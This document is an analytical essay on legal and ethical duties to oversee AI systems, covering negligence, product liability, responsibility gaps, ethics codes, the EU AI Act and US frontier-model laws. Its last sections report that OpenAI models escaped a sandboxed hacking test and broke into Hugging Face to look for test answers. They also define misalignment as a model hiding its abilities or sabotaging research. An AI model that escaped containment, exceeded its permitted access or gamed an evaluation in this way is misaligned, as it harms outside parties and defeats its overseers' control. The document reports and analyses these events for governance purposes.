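Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that this reasoning fails when the precaution is a human overseer who lacks the capacity to oversee. A hospital may buy an AI tool because it detects tumours from patterns that no doctor can see. The doctor then cannot verify its findings, so *B* becomes practically infinite and nobody is negligent under the formula. Alternatively, a court may reason backwards from the accident and conclude that someone must have failed to take care. Experts can often show why a bolt sheared, but even developers may be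 unable to explain why a neural network failed, so the court has less evidence to correct its hindsight. The blame may then fall on the person nearest the machine.

The recruiter's position suggests that the problem is less the formula than whose conduct a court applies it to. One recruiter cannot see a bias that shows only across thousands of applications, so reading more slowly would cost money without lowering *P*. A court applying the formula would therefore be right to find that the recruiter was not negligent. The formula gives a bad answer only if the court never asks what the employer or the vendor could have done, since either might have found the bias with a spreadsheet.

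Htin's proposals also move attention to the organisations. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the job around what people can do. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer showed it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Htin expects such rules to make a deployer's breach "mathematically evident", which is optimistic, since there is little reliable data on how often AI systems fail. Choi also doubts that existing standards can settle much. The best-known American one, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment".

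### Product liability and the European rules

Product liability concerns whether a product was defective. It is strict in principle, but Choi reports that US courts now decide most product cases by asking what was reasonable, much as they would in a negligence case. It is also unclear whether US law counts an AI system as a "product" if its makers keep changing it behind the scenes.

The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new version into national law. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, explains that the new version introduces duties to disclose evidence. In some situations, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court also presumes that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, unless the company proves otherwise. If an infusion pump gives a patient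 the wrong dose because of an error in its AI software, the patient may not have to explain what happened inside the model. A manufacturer that kept good logs and test records will find it easier to answer the claim.

The directive will do little for the rejected job applicant because it covers death, injury and damage to property or personal data files, but not discrimination or financial loss on its own.

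The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted court procedure to account for how hard it is to prove what an AI system did. The Commission dropped it from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and, according to Bauer, plans no replacement. Someone who claims that an employer was careless in overseeing AI therefore has to rely mainly on ordinary national rules of evidence.

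Some scholars would go further and make companies strictly liable for all harm from AI. Petrin objects that the risks vary too much between uses for one general rule, though strict liability may suit particular applications. Choi notes that strict liability is supposed to make companies use what they know about preventing harm. If developers don't know how to prevent it at a reasonable cost, the rule only penalizes them, although people who think AI isn't ready for release may want that. Strict liability is also no substitute for a duty to oversee, because a company that must pay for accidents however careful it is may decide that paying costs less than overseeing its systems.

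### The argument that nobody is responsible

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias held that people can justly be held responsible only for what they could control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between actions. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes how it will behave. The operator can therefore control it and is responsible for it, unless the machine departs from the manual, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules while in use. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to be held responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a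 "responsibility gap".

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. For half an hour it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor, who misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer did not program that behaviour and could not have predicted it.

In a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considered human oversight as a solution and rejected it. The machine was meant for places that had no expert to check its diagnoses. If every machine could have a human expert, Matthias wrote, nobody would need the machine. The AI Act nevertheless requires human oversight of some systems that organisations buy to save expert time.

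The argument is weakest where it infers that someone who cannot predict a system's particular action lacks control over it. As Choi describes negligence law, a developer has to foresee only the general kind of harm, and remains responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls. The lift's manufacturer could not foresee that executive's wait, but it could foresee that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes strand people. It could have programmed the lift to answer every call within five minutes. Matthias accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a warning, but treated that as a separate point, although it is the main one for a duty of oversight.

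### One gap or four

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. This is the culpability gap, in which people have a legitimate excuse for harm because they could not foresee or prevent it. A gap in moral accountability opens when people can no longer explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis. A gap in public accountability opens when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body because software engineers, often at private contractors, now make the real choices. Large bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machines could learn, and AI makes them worse.

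The most important gap for oversight is in forward-looking responsibility, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility. People who design or use AI may not know that they have a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that limiting a product's harm to its users is somebody else's job. They also describe soldiers who know that they must use an AI weapon lawfully, but have had too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. The manager and the soldiers may all be honest, but good faith cannot close this gap unless someone has also made the duty clear and given people the means to meet it.

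Others deny that there is much of a gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, warns against confusing a case where nobody is responsible with one where it is hard to tell who is. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, the crew had left doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was poor. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out each one's share, and many AI failures look more like this than like Matthias's lift.

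Petrin reaches a similar view from the law, calling true gaps "possible but likely rare". Courts have looked at how the organisation behind an AI system designed, tested, deployed and supervised it, not at whether the system itself did wrong. A tribunal in British Columbia, for instance, held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its website. Petrin accepts that a real gap could arise when everybody took reasonable care and an unforeseeable harm happened anyway, or when an offence requires intent or knowledge that no person or company had.

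The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that blameless accidents will happen but deny that this is new or especially troubling. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took proper care. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise the argument, such accidents are acceptable if the technology reduces risk overall and for each person affected, and if its makers keep failures as rare as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming the answer, because lawyers are still arguing about what counts as proper care for AI. Their reply is persuasive because engineers have had centuries to learn what a careful bridge-builder does, while AI developers have no comparable body of practice.

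### What the dispute means for a duty held in advance

Even if Matthias is right about blame, there is still a duty to oversee AI systems, because it takes more to justify blaming someone for an outcome than to justify expecting them to watch for it. The 2025 handbook chapter says that the supposed responsibility gap does not affect the duties that come with a role. If developers cannot predict exactly what a system will decide, they have to think harder about what might go wrong.

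Van de Poel and Sand argue that it is normally unfair to assign people responsibility for something they cannot influence. An employer cannot reasonably make a recruiter responsible for the fairness of ten thousand rankings if the recruiter has only an "approve" button. But people can take on responsibility for something they do not yet control, if they can reasonably expect to gain control by trying. Van de Poel and Sand think people may even be obliged to do this when the matter is serious, they are unusually able to deal with it, and they have a connection to the problem. A developer about to release a powerful system that nobody can yet monitor well seems to meet all three conditions. It should build the means to monitor the system, and if it cannot reasonably expect to succeed, it has a strong reason not to release the system.

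The sceptics' position depends even more on a duty that applies before harm occurs. If most harm from AI can be traced to an earlier failure in design, testing or supervision, courts need to know what each party should have done at that stage. Simpson and Müller can tolerate blameless accidents only because they assume people have already taken every reasonable precaution.

Petrin's two remaining gaps call for different responses. Where everyone took care and the harm was unforeseeable, no better oversight was possible, and the remaining question is who should pay for the harm. Matthias noted that societies already spread such costs through taxes and insurance. Where an offence requires knowledge, oversight can supply it. Once a quarterly report shows that the tool rejects nearly every applicant over fifty, the managers who read it can no longer claim that nobody knew. Some companies may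 prefer not to commission such a report, which is a good reason for the law to require checks as well as punish what people do with the results.

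## What do ethics guidelines and voluntary standards ask for?

Companies, governments and professional bodies published ethical guidelines for AI years before the EU passed its AI Act. The guidelines are not law, but they were early attempts to define who should oversee AI systems and how carefully. Lawmakers later borrowed from them.

### What the surveys found

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 guidelines, including 19 from companies and 18 from government agencies, and counted the principles in them. Responsibility appeared in 60, as often as preventing harm and behind only transparency (73) and fairness (68). But the guidelines rarely defined responsibility, and the category included accountability, liability and "acting with integrity". A guideline that only called on companies to settle by contract who pays for damage could therefore count the same as one that called on engineers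 to keep checking their systems.

Acting with integrity is the closest of these ideas to good faith. Jobin and colleagues cite only three documents that recommend it and do not report what it means in those documents. In everyday use, "integrity" suggests honesty more than effort, so a guideline that recommends it may still leave out the effort that good faith also requires. Jobin and colleagues found it striking that so many guidelines promoted responsibility but so few stressed a duty of integrity for everyone who develops or deploys AI. They connected this with a wider failure to turn principles into requirements that people can act on.

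The guidelines also differed on who is responsible. Some named developers, others designers, "institutions" or the whole industry, and they differed on whether an AI system could be held accountable as a person is. Human oversight appeared occasionally as a means to other goals, such as transparency or safety, but was not one of the eleven principles in the survey.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) sorts 47 principles into themes and treats accountability, professional responsibility and human control of technology as separate themes. Separating them suits the duty to oversee better than merging them would, because a company can employ conscientious engineers and answer every question from a regulator, yet still sell a tool that nobody can stop.

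Later surveys cover more documents but have similar findings. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) reviews several of these surveys, the largest covering 200 guidelines, and accountability is still among the most common principles. It also cites Franzke, who examined 70 guidelines in 2022 and complained that they largely ignore how to put the principles into practice. Governments have meanwhile kept issuing guidance. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) assessed 376 frameworks across 135 countries and jurisdictions.

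### Who should oversee, and how well

Four texts show the range of what guidelines ask for. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 and last revised it in May 2024. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* in 2021. A group of experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018.

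The OECD addresses "AI actors", meaning any organisation or individual with an active role in a system's life, and expects each to act according to that role. The vendor of a CV-screening tool, the employer that uses it and the recruiter who checks its rankings could all qualify. UNESCO's text is mainly for governments, although *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, from the UK National Commission for UNESCO, describes it as applying to any organisation, company or individual that develops or implements AI. The EU guidelines are about as broad. The ACM wrote its code for individual computing professionals, so it covers the vendor's engineers but not the vendor or the recruiter.

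The OECD asks AI actors to provide "capacity for human agency and oversight". The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. UNESCO lists human oversight separately from responsibility and accountability. The EU experts made human agency and oversight the first of seven requirements and added that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. None of these texts specifies how long a recruiter, for example, should spend on a CV.

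The guidelines are less clear about whether they ask for effort or for results. In practice, the OECD's principles are close to a duty of means, although parts of them sound like a duty of result. They say that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" and that AI actors are accountable for a system's proper functioning. But they only rule out "unreasonable" risks, and what an actor has to do depends on its role, the context and the state of the art. The governments that signed up have undertaken even less, because an OECD recommendation isn't legally binding and only creates an expectation that they will do their best.

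The ACM code mostly asks for effort as well, including thorough evaluation of systems and extraordinary care in finding the risks of machine learning. Its one firm limit is that a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict should not go into use unless professionals frequently reassess those risks during use. The EU guidelines come closer to requiring a result in one respect, because their accountability requirement, which *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps* (2026) summarises, includes redress as well as audits and the reporting of negative effects. An applicant wronged by a tool needs redress however hard the vendor tried to prevent the mistake.

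The texts also treat legal liability differently. The OECD's principles include accountability but never mention liability. UNESCO names both ethical and legal responsibility and asks governments to make sure that both can always be traced to a person or an existing legal entity, which rules out holding the AI system itself responsible. The EU experts said that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, but wrote only about the last two. Someone who breaks the ACM code can lose their membership, but *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) points out that expulsion does not stop a software engineer from working, because the job generally requires no licence.

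### From a principle to a named person

Management standards describe how an organisation should run its affairs, so they are more specific about who does what. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The "govern" function covers policies, roles and lines of responsibility, and the other three depend on it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a complete management system for AI, from leadership and planning to performance evaluation and improvement. Both are voluntary, but an organisation can have an outside auditor certify that it meets the ISO standard.

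*Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), approved on 26 January 2026, sets out six steps for finding and dealing with the harm a company's AI might do. For each step, it lists the related parts of the NIST framework, the ISO standard, the EU AI Act and about a dozen other frameworks. The OECD cautions that related provisions are not equivalent, so a company that follows one framework has not necessarily met another.

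Suppose the employer wants to apply the OECD principle that people should be able to override or shut down a system that misbehaves. Recruiters can currently move individual applicants up the list, but nobody has clear authority to switch the tool off.

The employer first has to give somebody that authority. The guidance recommends that the board take responsibility for responsible business conduct in AI and that senior managers oversee the checks. Staff whose decisions most affect the risk should be given specific tasks, and everyone should know who reports to whom. Here the head of recruitment might get the power to suspend the tool, and recruiters would report suspicious rankings to that person. NIST's "govern" function and the leadership clause of ISO/IEC 42001 cover this work.

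The head of recruitment also needs to know when to use this power. The guidance suggests setting thresholds for acceptable risk. The employer might require the tool to stop if applicants over fifty reach interviews less than half as often as equally qualified younger ones. The guidance also describes a fuller response plan for developers and operators of AI systems, written before release. The plan sets out which events call for action, who decides, and how much of the response is automatic. An employer could use the same kind of plan.

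The next task is keeping records. The guidance recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems and writing down their risks and any decisions about them, and the ISO standard has controls for monitoring a system and logging events. The employer could record each time a recruiter changed a ranking, what the tool had recommended, and why the recruiter changed it. If the head of recruitment looked at a warning and decided to leave the tool running, the employer should record that decision too.

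Finally, the guidance recommends periodic reviews or audits of whether the arrangement works, by the company's own staff or outsiders, with the results reported to the appropriate level of management. ISO/IEC 42001 covers this under performance evaluation and improvement, and NIST under "measure". A reviewer might find that the tool crossed the threshold in March and nobody stopped it until June. The employer would then have to find out whether the figures arrived late or the head of recruitment was reluctant to lose the tool during a busy hiring season.

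None of these tasks guarantees a fair ranking, and the OECD doesn't expect them to. It calls due diligence "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement" and accepts that a small firm will do less than a large one. It uses "good faith" mostly to describe how companies should treat the people their AI affects. It says consultation should go both ways and happen before major decisions, and that a company with trade secrets to protect must still make "good faith efforts" to communicate. The OECD also says its recommendations are separate from legal liability.

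In *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, the civil-society network OECD Watch credits the guidance with practical steps that many laws and standards lack, but regrets that it does not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. The OECD left its approach open so that it would not go out of date, and it expects each company to work out its own priorities. That is reasonable for a fast-changing technology, but it also means that a company can assign every role and keep every record while leaving the most awkward risk off its list.

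### Do codes change what people do?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US. The participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told one group, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other group that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

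Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of ethical problems, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one case, they could take company data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office to finish the work. Five of the 49 professionals with the code chose the hard drive, as did 6 of the 56 without it. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the 11 problems, among students or professionals. Leaving out the two students who had apparently not looked at the code properly did not change this result.

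One of the problems resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, while some of the other students had been. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than codes do. This finding is weaker than the main one because students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who followed the news may have been more cautious to begin with.

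The experiment does not prove that codes are useless, because with about fifty professionals in each group it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. The comparison group had heard that the company cared about ethics too, so the experiment tested only whether the code adds anything to a general appeal. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect.

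The participants also had no incentive to follow the code, which may matter more than what it said. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, which found that merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations had built them into their culture and actively enforced them. A sentence about human oversight in the staff handbook probably matters less to a recruiter than a manager who asks every Friday about three rejected CVs.

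### Why principles work better in medicine

More broadly, Mittelstadt compares AI with medicine, whose ethical principles many AI guidelines resemble. Doctors and patients both basically want the patient to be healthy, and the law and the profession's rules require doctors to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. The vendor of a CV-screening tool works for the employer and its own shareholders, and the applicant isn't a party to either relationship.

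Medicine also has a long record of what good doctors do, which the profession has revised after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on human beings. Ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies turn general principles into rules for daily work, and a doctor who breaks those rules may face a malpractice suit or lose the right to practise. AI developers have methods for building values into a design, but researchers tried them mostly in universities, where there is less pressure to cut costs.

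Mittelstadt argues that without these supports, agreement on principles can hide disagreement about what they mean. Two managers may both want a hiring tool to be fair, but one thinks it should put forward men and women in equal proportions and the other thinks it should treat identical CVs identically. They discover the disagreement only when someone has to set the tool up. A company also gives up nothing by signing a vague code, and may improve its reputation.

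Some of this has become outdated since 2019. Management standards now offer a way to turn principles into tasks, though there is little evidence that they reduce harm. The EU and some other governments have also passed binding rules. The first difference from medicine has changed least, as there is still no one at the vendor whose main duty is to protect applicants.

Mittelstadt also thought that AI ethics focused too much on the behaviour of individual professionals and too little on the organisations and business models that constrain them. He proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, beginning with products such as facial recognition for the police. Professional bodies could then impose a serious penalty by revoking a licence. But an engineer can rarely decide alone whether a company releases a product, so the company would need duties of its own, as Mittelstadt argued.

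### From guidelines to law

Defenders of codes can reply that an experiment lasting an afternoon is the wrong test, since guidelines may have most of their effect by shaping later laws and standards. Good evidence supports this. The AI Act's definition of an AI system is nearly word for word the one the OECD adopted in November 2023, and the Act's preamble cites the EU experts' seven requirements. The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and in June the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from them. The OECD also reports that governments increasingly write its expectations about due diligence into law, although it has an interest in saying so.

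But Mittelstadt points out that companies' promises to regulate themselves give policymakers a reason not to pass new laws. In Europe the guidelines evidently did not prevent legislation, but it has been slow. The EU experts published their requirements in 2019, and the AI Act's oversight duties for CV-screening tools will apply only from December 2027. In the more than eight years between, applicants will have depended on older laws and on whatever employers and vendors chose to do.

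Codes can be useful in the meantime if somebody checks a company against its own promises. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that AI principles are vague and provide little accountability, but proposes that internal auditors use them as the standard for judging a system before release. If the vendor has promised that people will remain in control of its products, an auditor can ask who at the employer can stop the CV tool, and whether anyone has tried to. A company can easily pass such an audit by promising little, or avoid it by promising nothing. In 2023, only 47 of 150 companies in the World Benchmarking Alliance's digital inclusion benchmark had published AI principles, 14 of them after pressure from investors, according to figures cited by the OECD.

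## What must developers do to oversee their own models?

Guidelines left each developer to decide how much oversight to promise, but some of that oversight is now a legal duty. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that other people can oversee them, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage the risks themselves. California, New York and Illinois instead require the largest developers to publish their own safety rules.

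### Designing for the overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act is a duty about design. A developer must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseer to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
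- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Before selling a CV-screening tool, the vendor has to consider how recruiters will oversee it. The vendor might have the tool show which parts of a CV lowered an applicant's score, and warn recruiters that it was tested on very few foreign qualifications. The vendor also has to make the ranking practical to override. If moving one applicant up the list takes a written justification and a manager's signature, most recruiters will leave the list as it is. Decisions need to be reversible too, and a recruiter cannot take back a rejection that the tool emailed a second after ranking the CV. If the tool holds rejections for a day, the recruiter has time to change them.

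The developer can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. In both cases, the measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. For instance, the vendor could instruct employers to have a trained recruiter read every rejected CV. That is cheaper than redesigning the tool, but it works only if employers follow the instruction.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

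Article 14 combines a duty to achieve a result with a duty that depends on judgement. A tool that users cannot stop breaches the article however hard the vendor tried, but people can disagree about whether an explanation is clear enough for a recruiter. Although the vendor does not have to guarantee that recruiters catch mistakes, a separate duty in the Act requires it to keep collecting data on how the tool performs after the sale. A vendor that learns that recruiters never use the override therefore has a reason to redesign it.

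### Who answers for risk inside the company

A general-purpose model, which can write code as well as summarise contracts, has no single intended use and often no identifiable overseer. The Act sets separate duties for the developers of such models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

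The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

The Code asks companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four roles. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles the risk. The executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors and supports them, and should not also run the business activities that create the risk. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the arrangements work. The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and encourage employees to challenge decisions.

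Delaware's courts require directors to try to set up a monitoring system but let them decide what it looks like. The Code is more demanding because it separates the executive who wants to release a model from the one who checks whether the release is safe. An honest executive with both jobs might still find reasons to believe the model was ready.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company divides the work. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older document about the gravest risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework*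 does not specify whether the Irish directors can stop a release or what happens if they disagree with the leadership.

### A year of presumed good faith

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Code came out, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, promised that during that year it would not accuse signatories of breaking the Code if they had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing. It would consider them to be acting in good faith and help them reach full compliance.

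Good faith has a weaker meaning here than in Delaware, where judges look at what directors did. The AI Office was prepared to infer it from a signature. That was reasonable at the start, since no company can set up an independent risk function in three weeks. But the Office could not tell from the promise whether a company was hiring auditors or had signed and was waiting.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

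The Commission can impose these fines for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones. A developer that honestly believed its evaluations were adequate can still be fined if it was careless, so the rule is stricter than Delaware's test for directors. Signing the Code still helps a little, because the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

### California's law and its good-faith exception

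California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which are developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. It imposes extra duties on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

California requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, according to the text reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the company will take, its use of outside assessors and its response to safety incidents. Another subject is the risk from models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms.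 The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of that internal risk, by default every three months.

SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds and choose their own safeguards. A company can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

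The word "and" means that a statement must be both honest and reasonable for the exception to apply. Suppose a developer announces that it has run every test in its framework, but one team skipped a test. If the executive who made the announcement had a signed report from that team and no reason to doubt it, the statement was honest and reasonable, so the exception applies. If the executive assumed the tests were complete without asking, the statement was honest but probably not reasonable. If the executive knew about the missing test, the statement was dishonest, even if the paperwork would have convinced any outsider.

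The exception applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to comply with the framework. In the case of the signed report, the developer could avoid liability for the announcement and still be liable for skipping the test. In this respect, the duty to comply with a published framework is closer to a duty of result, although a company can write a framework that commits it to little more than effort.

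The attorney general enforces the law, which also protects whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

### New York and Illinois

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois together as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three laws require developers to publish their safety practices but let them decide most of what those practices are.

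New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts could then have held developers to a standard that the developers had not written themselves. The ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor, who wanted the law to follow California's.

The final version is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, whereas California normally allows 15 days. A repeated violation can bring a penalty of up to $3 million. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers. This office may matter most for the duty to oversee, because a published framework does little unless someone is paid to read it and ask questions.

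### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need more safeguards?

The first public dispute over SB 53 began five weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code. In the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated a model "High" for cybersecurity for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough for that category. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations, so OpenAI could not rule it out and applied the rating as a precaution.

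For models with High cybersecurity capability, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against misuse by customers and, for "large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without the misalignment safeguards and so broke California's law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

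OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In a note near the end of the system card, the company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in proxy tests, and the company's experts agreed. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

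The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table, in the column that explains the danger. A model that is skilled at hacking and can also work alone for long periods might escape the company's restrictions and monitoring. A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when an autonomous model also has a High capability. That entry would be partly redundant if High cybersecurity capability were enough by itself.

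However, the column listing the required safeguards contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's research, Gallagher reports that two other commentators on AI safety, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, listed misalignment safeguards as only "probably" required.

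The critics have the better argument. Someone who wants to know what a rating requires will look in the column of requirements. OpenAI also wrote the document and could have corrected it before the release. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and this approach is at least as justified when the drafter alone judges whether it has complied.

OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also thin. The company admits in the system card that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on substitutes. It treated this uncertainty as a reason not to apply safeguards, although it had applied them when it was uncertain about hacking. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and acknowledged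 that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

Even if OpenAI broke the *Preparedness Framework*, it may not have broken the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is the framework that SB 53 requires, and describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the company's own approach, which sometimes goes further than the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is undated, so it is unclear whether this division already applied in February. If it did, the missing safeguards would not in themselves have breached the duty to comply. If the *Preparedness Framework* was the binding document, good faith would not excuse the missing safeguards, because the exception does not cover conduct. Good faith could excuse only the company's statement that it had complied, and only if that statement was also reasonable.

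The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. A court could have settled what the framework meant, but so far only OpenAI's interpretation has had any practical effect.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the attacker was its own AI.

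KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models, which included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were told to hack and were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. They found a way onto the internet, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. No one had told them to leave the test or attack another company.

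The most important detail for a duty of oversight is that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. In a letter to OpenAI about the incident on 4 August, a group of state attorneys general, including the Iowa Attorney General (2026), complained that the company had never confirmed that its isolated environment was isolated.

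The incident revived the February dispute. GPT-5.3-Codex may have lacked long-range autonomy, but the models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. In a second article, published in July, Nolan asked OpenAI the more serious question of whether the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

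Several experts thought that they had. Johnston agreed, on a plain reading, but thought the point was arguable, because one version of the threshold refers to unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this case may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer directly but promised a review with outside advisers and a public technical report.

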